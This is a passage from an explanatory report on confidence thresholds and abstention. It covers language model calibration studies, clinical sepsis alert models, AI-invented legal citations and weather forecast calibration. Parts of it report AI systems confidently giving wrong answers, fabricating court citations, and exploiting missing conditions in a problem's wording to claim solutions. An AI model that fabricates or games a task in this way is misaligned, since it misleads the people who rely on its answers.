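The strongest language models make fewer mistakes on most questions than the models in most of the experiments above. But a confidence threshold stops the remaining mistakes only if the model's confidence drops on the questions it gets wrong. Researchers have tested this on obscure facts, unknowable details and unsolved problems in mathematics.

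### Signs that models can judge their own answers

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a confidence score called P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "yes" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether the answer is correct. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), they also found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated until a single temperature setting was adjusted. Such an adjustment barely changes the order of the scores, so the training had probably distorted their size more than their ranking.

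ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, measures the stated confidence of 15 newer models. The researchers keep its 200 multiple-choice questions private so that no model can learn the answers in training. A quarter of the questions require imagining a physical scene, a quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter require exact recall of details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the model picks one of four options and gives the probability that its choice is right.

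Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives an average Brier score of 0.1875. Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both accuracy and good confidence judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. Had it stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence lowered its score by a little over a quarter. The volunteer was right about 70% of the time and would have scored about 0.21 with constant confidence, so varying it halved the score. The two scored about the same because the model gave more right answers and the volunteer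 was better at judging which answers to trust. With only one volunteer, we can infer little from this comparison about people in general.

The unknowable questions caused little of the overconfidence. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these questions and were right more often than that. Flash-Lite's overconfidence was worst on the spatial and recall questions, where a wrong option can look familiar. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which means many of its mistakes would pass a high confidence threshold.

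Confidence also affects whether a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first without and then with an option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

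The researchers then directly changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. This is good evidence that low confidence causes abstention.

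But abstaining improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Declining the same number at random would have left accuracy unchanged on average, and declining every question it would have got wrong would have raised accuracy to 100%. Pushing Gemma towards high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

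### Wrong answers on obscure facts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of specialist knowledge that includes an explicit instruction to abstain. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software. Models answer from memory, without a search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

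net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right).

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It does not answer 21% of the questions correctly, and it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of those (12/21). Rounding in the published figures could put this share between about 51% and 63%.

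How much these errors matter depends on the use. If a wrong answer loses nine points, as it does for the medical assistant, the model would gain 79 points and lose about 108 on every 100 questions, so it would do better to decline them all. The test doesn't require that much caution, so these results don't show that the model couldn't be more careful. But an operator in a high-stakes setting would need a stricter rule than an instruction to answer only when confident.

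Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of 4%, so each answers at most 4% of all questions incorrectly. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so neither Gemini version can score above 64. At their hallucination rate, that implies an accuracy of no more than about 66%, so they must give fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.2.

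If a Gemini 4 model were right on 60% of questions, it would be wrong on 1.6%, and its net score would be about 58, well below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, the Gemini model would gain about 46 points per 100 questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 would lose 29. The Gemini model would move ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer was about twice the reward for a right one.

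A low hallucination rate, like a low selective error, can come from answering very few questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and is far smaller than the two models with lower rates.

When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table compares two models from that time with the current leader. All three wrong-answer shares, the two Claude models' hallucination rates and GPT-5's net score were calculated with the formulas above.

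| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Between the two Claude models, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, but the hallucination rate did not. The improvement seems to come from broader knowledge rather than better detection of gaps in that knowledge. This matters to an operator who faces novel queries, because extra knowledge helps only with the facts a model has learned. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

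### One hundred open conjectures

Unsolved problems are novel in a stronger sense, because a model's training data cannot contain their solutions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes.

On August 12, 2026, the researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. They asked for half to be little known and half to be fairly well known to specialists. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success before attempting it. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, searching the literature, running computations and using several copies of itself in parallel. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the proof checker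 Lean confirmed the proofs.

The main analysis excluded thirteen problems. Eight were already solved when the model gave its probabilities, including two that the model had solved while drawing up the list. It had wrongly described five of the eight as open. Three others turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. For the last two, the model had found valid answers to the questions as written, but only by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. One became trivial when a certain number was set to zero. The researchers did not count these answers as solutions to the intended problems.

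On the remaining 87 problems, the average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% confidence on every question would have given 0.25, and stating the true success rate of 10.3% would have given 0.093.

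The ranking was better, with Khaitan and colleagues reporting an AUROC of 0.714. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because there were only nine successes, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. The ranking was probably better than chance, but how much better is unclear.

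A threshold of 0.75 would have selected 17 problems, of which the model solved four, or 24%. It solved five of the other 70, or 7%. The scores would therefore have been useful for allocating computing time, since a selected problem was 3.3 times as likely to be solved, even though the success rate was far below 75%. Recalibration could correct the scores, but no score band in these data had a success rate above 38%, so a system with calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.75 would probably have declined every problem.

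Khaitan and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. The model often gave high probabilities to problems with a structure it could exploit, and these were in fact easier. For example, one argument settled two linked problems, and another settled three. But the model also repeatedly treated a plausible plan as a nearly finished proof. It gave its highest probability, 90%, to a problem that it only reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

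A model can rank problems just by telling promising ones from hopeless ones, but to be calibrated it must also know how often a promising plan fails at the last step. A problem's statement doesn't contain that information. A record of earlier attempts would, but no such record exists yet for a new kind of problem. Open conjectures are also a biased sample of problems with plausible plans, because mathematicians have already solved many of those where the obvious plan works.

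The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and had to find 100 with a probability of at least 50%, so it may have raised some estimates to fill the list. Nearly half of the 87 are in the lowest band, as one would expect if it did. This can't explain the upper bands, because the model could have given lower estimates there, yet it solved only three of the nine problems it rated at 0.80 or above. The study covers only one model and one field, and some of the problems are linked, so the nine successes are weaker evidence than nine separate ones would be.

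The model was also predicting whether it would find a solution, whereas a medical assistant's confidence score judges a finished answer. When the model failed, it usually reported partial progress without claiming a solution, so most failures wasted only computing time. This is possible in mathematics because a proof checker can catch a bad proof. Most medical questions have no such check, so an overconfident prediction would more often lead to a wrong answer.

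### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers reward them for it. They first made this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025 and developed it in *Nature* in 2026. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is always the better strategy under this rule, so developers who choose between models by test scores will tend to choose models that guess.

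On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions, answering 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 points per 100 questions, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one may score a reply with factual errors above "I don't know". They think a separate test for hallucinations doesn't solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

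One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question. A prompt might say that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer zero and an abstention 0.75. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The threshold is the same if abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses three points. Stating the rule means a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

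One experiment used SimpleQA to test a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised the model's average score per question from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

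Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more often as the penalty grew, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

The argument convincingly explains why developers have had little incentive to fix overconfidence. It does not establish whether better incentives would produce a model with reliable thresholds, but training experiments can test this.

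### Training for calibrated abstention

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, built the scoring rule into training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on a large set of maths problems. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward.

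Their first method gave the model a random threshold t with each problem. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), the rule Kalai and colleagues recommend. The method failed because the trained model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold in the prompt, and it abstained too much even when the threshold was zero.

The second method removed the threshold from the prompt. The model stated a probability p with each answer, and the reward was the average of what it would have earned over all possible thresholds, if it answered at those up to p and abstained at those above. With the points rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this average is

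2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. For q = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 gives 0.27. Software outside the model then compares p with the threshold the operator chooses.

The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and SimpleQA, whose questions are unrelated to the training problems.

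| | BeyondAIME, before | BeyondAIME, after | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.1% | 39.5% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| AUROC | 0.715 | 0.902 | 0.561 | 0.704 |
| Calibration error | 0.632 | 0.177 | 0.821 | 0.459 |

On the maths problems, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's, which had an AUROC of 0.706. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects in which the model lacks knowledge. The SimpleQA results partly support this, since both AUROC and calibration error improved after training. But a calibration error of 0.459 is far too large for a fixed confidence threshold to be reliable.

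With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the model gave wrong answers to between 40% and 46% of the SimpleQA questions after training, about half as many as before. But it could answer so few of the questions correctly that at least 89% of the answers it gave were wrong. If its confidence had been calibrated, the threshold would have kept that share at or below 50%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify one reason why such training falls short. Before it begins, models almost always state high confidence. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can adjust only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence gets almost no training on when to do so. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model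 had 39.1% lower accuracy on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they first add a stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. This improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks.

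Training that rewards only right answers may discourage abstention. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues that uses many kinds of unanswerable question. It showed that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining and lead them to confidently make things up. On ConfidenceBench, by contrast, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard reasoning effort (Brier score 0.117) than at low effort (0.141). These results are compatible because more thinking time can help a model catch arithmetic mistakes, but a reward for reaching an answer doesn't teach it to recognize questions that have no answer.

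### Whether models obey a stated threshold

An operator might write the threshold into the prompt instead of using a separate confidence score. Moon tested whether open models follow such an instruction, using short factual questions and the prompt wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The test covered 12 versions of four models with three to eight billion parameters.

At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. That increase is not enough to conclude that the models had become suitably careful. A stricter threshold should never reduce abstention, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

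The individual decisions were inconsistent too. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at any higher one. One version broke this rule on 40% of the questions, though the average was 13.5%.

The models barely followed the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy. Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

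Stronger models respond more, but they don't follow the number exactly either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

1.8 × confidence − 97.6, both in percent.

At 80% confidence this gives about 46%, so the model often declined questions when its confidence was well above the instructed threshold. On the same questions, Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best. The same instruction can therefore make one model too cautious and barely affect another.

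Moon also trained one of the small models to follow thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered fewer questions at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, than at the stricter 0.5 (17% versus 31%). At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still undid the abstention. An operator could easily add such a request for reasons unrelated to safety.

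Keeping the threshold outside the model avoids these problems, because software always applies the number correctly. Moon did this with a recalibrated version of P(True). The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and were right on 71%, 82% and 89% of those. These results depended on calibrating with answers to the same set of questions. When the calibration came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, another collection of factual questions, the models answered 29% at a threshold of 0.75, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong. When the two collections were swapped, the threshold was too cautious. An operator with only one of the collections could not have known which error to expect.

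## Records from systems in use: hospitals and courts

For years, hospitals have used software that estimates a patient's risk of a complication from the medical record and alerts clinicians when the score reaches a fixed threshold. This threshold depends on past cases, as an abstention threshold does, but the system differs from abstention because nobody takes over the patients who trigger no alert. Hospitals also record what happens to each patient afterwards, so researchers can check the scores against outcomes.

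### Scores that drift while the ranking holds

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) covers seven models built from 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and each tested on the next nine years of admissions. All seven ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, linked the growing overestimates to falling rates of the outcomes the models predicted, which is what label shift would produce.

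Researchers often describe such drift with two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If only a changes, every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor. At a = −0.69, for example, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% is really 11%. One new estimate of a repairs every score.

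*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls this level drift and reports it in a Polish registry of intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. These changes partly cancelled out, so the model's *b* stayed near 1 and only *a* changed.

Other models need larger corrections. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model that was not yet in clinical use kept an AUROC of almost 0.90 at a new site, but its calibration slope, b, fell to 0.304. If the intercept, a, is zero, a predicted 90% then corresponds to a true probability of 66%. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends re-estimating a and b from 6 to 12 months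 of a hospital's own admissions. That is practical for gradual drift, but a hospital facing a new disease cannot wait that long.

Choosing a particular type of model doesn't reliably prevent drift. In the kidney study, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks stayed better calibrated than regression models. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. Over time, b stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to between 0.88 and 0.93 for tree-based models.

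A fixed threshold can produce more errors as data drift over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a threshold of 10% risk. The model was trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it had in the earlier period, and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

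### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

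Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only 843, about 12%, involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold can't catch any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably add to them. The main fault was in how the model ranked patients, rather than where the threshold was set.

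Shift may not explain all of the gap between the two sets of results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. Still, the model also did poorly elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between sites. The studies used different alert thresholds (5, 6 and 8).

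*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later test in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which usually means a clinician already suspects an infection. A score like this can therefore look informative on past records but be useless for a case nobody has recognised yet.

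### The alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a change in the patients that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many feverish patients now had a virus instead. By this account it was an outcome shift, in which the same symptoms implied a different chance of sepsis.

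*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the increase in alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on an average day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

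Some of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If the only change had been the loss of patients who triggered no alerts, the share would have risen to 953/6,634, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day mean the remaining patients were sicker or had different illnesses.

The study didn't check whether the alerts were correct, so it can't show that the error rate rose. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 died or needed a transfer to intensive care. An alert about one of these patients may have correctly warned of danger, even if the usual response to bacterial sepsis was wrong. The evidence that the alerts were spurious comes from the hospital's clinicians, who could easily notice the extra alerts. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, the model would have missed more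 patients and the nurses would have had no extra alerts to report.

### Newer systems and local tuning

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It outperformed the first version at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers found each site's score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

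| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores run from 0 to 100, but the same threshold gives different results at different hospitals, even after local tuning. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would get more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist hospitals, where sepsis often develops later in a complicated stay.

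The second version also abstains, in effect. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded those scores and the patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only 42% of the total.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems whose models and thresholds were left unchanged by the large healthcare organisation using them. Calibration drifted in all four, often before the ranking detectably changed. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. That suggests a score shift, because a patient whose blood test arrives late can get a different score from an identical patient whose result is already on file. But four anonymous systems can't show how common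 this is, and the association doesn't prove that missing and late data caused the decline.

### Models that held up

Some models have lasted much better. The Veterans Affairs system has used one to predict hospital deaths for about 15 years. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* explains that staff recalibrate it every year and can draw on about 550,000 hospitalizations a year to do so. They use the model to compare hospitals, not to trigger treatment, so its predictions probably have little effect on the deaths used to check its accuracy.

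Drift can also be harmless. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The models' ranking of patients by risk stayed stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models' clinical benefit, measured by weighing correct alerts against false ones at a range of thresholds, did not change. Drift affects that balance only when it moves scores across a threshold.

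An old model does not always get much worse, either. In a simulation of children's emergency admissions, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none over several years that included major disruptions. The expected calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without it. The difference is noticeable, but 0.052 is still far below the errors above 0.3 that image classifiers showed under heavy simulated cloud.

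Moving a model between hospitals seems harder. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, notes that a model called Sepsis Watch performed strongly across health systems, but describes such results as uncommon. When the main difference is how often the condition occurs, a small correction may be enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns a heart complication of Kawasaki disease that affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese cohort and 9.7% in another. The researchers corrected the resulting miscalibration by re-estimating a single parameter.

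### When an alert changes the outcome

An alert that works can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and the alert threshold is 20%. Clinicians treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases, so 15 patients develop sepsis instead of 30. In the hospital's records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, the next 100 such patients get a score of 15%, so clinicians receive no alert and 30 patients develop sepsis.

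ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. In the simulation, acting on a model's predictions of death or kidney injury could degrade both that model and others that used the same patients' data.

The effect on patients can be large. In a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert system, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. But if the alerts caused even part of the difference, the outcomes don't measure the risk patients would have faced without them.

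Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt clinicians to do both, and so help create the diagnosis that confirms it. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version went live, which is some reassurance, but the first version had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rates may have had the same bias. During the study the second version sent alerts while the first ran silently, so any such bias would also have favoured the second version in the comparison. Running both silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

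### Invented citations in court

Court records are more limited because they list only failures. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported a total of 129 in 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 2,334 as of November 23, 2026.

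One of the best-documented entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the citations after the court questioned them.

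Whether 2,334 cases mean that such errors are common depends on how many filings people prepared with AI, which nobody has counted. The database gained 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. If they came from 100,000 such filings, about one filing in 270 led to a recorded case, but if they came from 10 million, about one in 27,000 did. Surveys don't provide the number of filings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That survey counted people rather than filings, and most cases in the database involve people representing themselves. The database also omits every invented citation that no court noticed.

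Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. If AI use in legal work is still growing, the rate of detected failures has probably fallen faster than the count. But lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, and courts may take months to rule on a filing, so the decline doesn't measure how much the models improved.

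Controlled tests can measure a hallucination rate because researchers know how many questions they asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That rate applies to answers before a lawyer checks them, so it can't be converted into a rate for court filings.

Even a reliable error rate for filings would not test a confidence threshold. The database lists the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not the model's confidence. A researcher would need that figure for both genuine and invented citations to see whether any threshold could have separated them.

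## How weather services keep probabilities calibrated

Weather services have the records that the court database lacks. They store a probability with each forecast and usually learn the outcome within days. Unlike a sepsis alert, a rain forecast can't change the outcome it predicts. For more than fifty years, services have used such records to correct their forecasts. They have to keep redoing the corrections because they often upgrade their forecasting models, and a better model can make an old correction wrong.

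### Why raw forecasts are biased and too narrow

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how its current state will develop. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so services run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often with small changes to the model as well. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. If 10 of 50 members forecast a temperature above 22 degrees tomorrow, the raw probability is 20%.

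These raw percentages are unreliable, partly because all the members share the model's faults. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS) for calibrating wind speed/power* (Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small hill just east of a weather station. The model's grid is too coarse to include the hill, so its wind forecasts for the station are less accurate when the wind blows from the east. Every member leaves out the hill, so averaging the members can't remove the error.

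The members' forecasts are also too close together on average, because the spread of an ensemble doesn't cover all the sources of uncertainty (Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski, 2019, *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*). The counting argument behind conformal prediction provides a test. If the real temperature behaved like one more member of a 51-member ensemble, it would be equally likely to take any of 52 ranks, so it would fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 cases out of 52, or 3.8%.

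Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, examine ensemble temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for 122 European stations in 2018, up to five days ahead. The temperature fell outside the forecast range in 30.4% of cases, eight times as often as it should have. The range was 4.4 degrees wide on average, while corrected forecasts needed intervals of 6.6 to 7.9 degrees to contain about 94% to 96% of the temperatures.

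### From Model Output Statistics to ensemble regression

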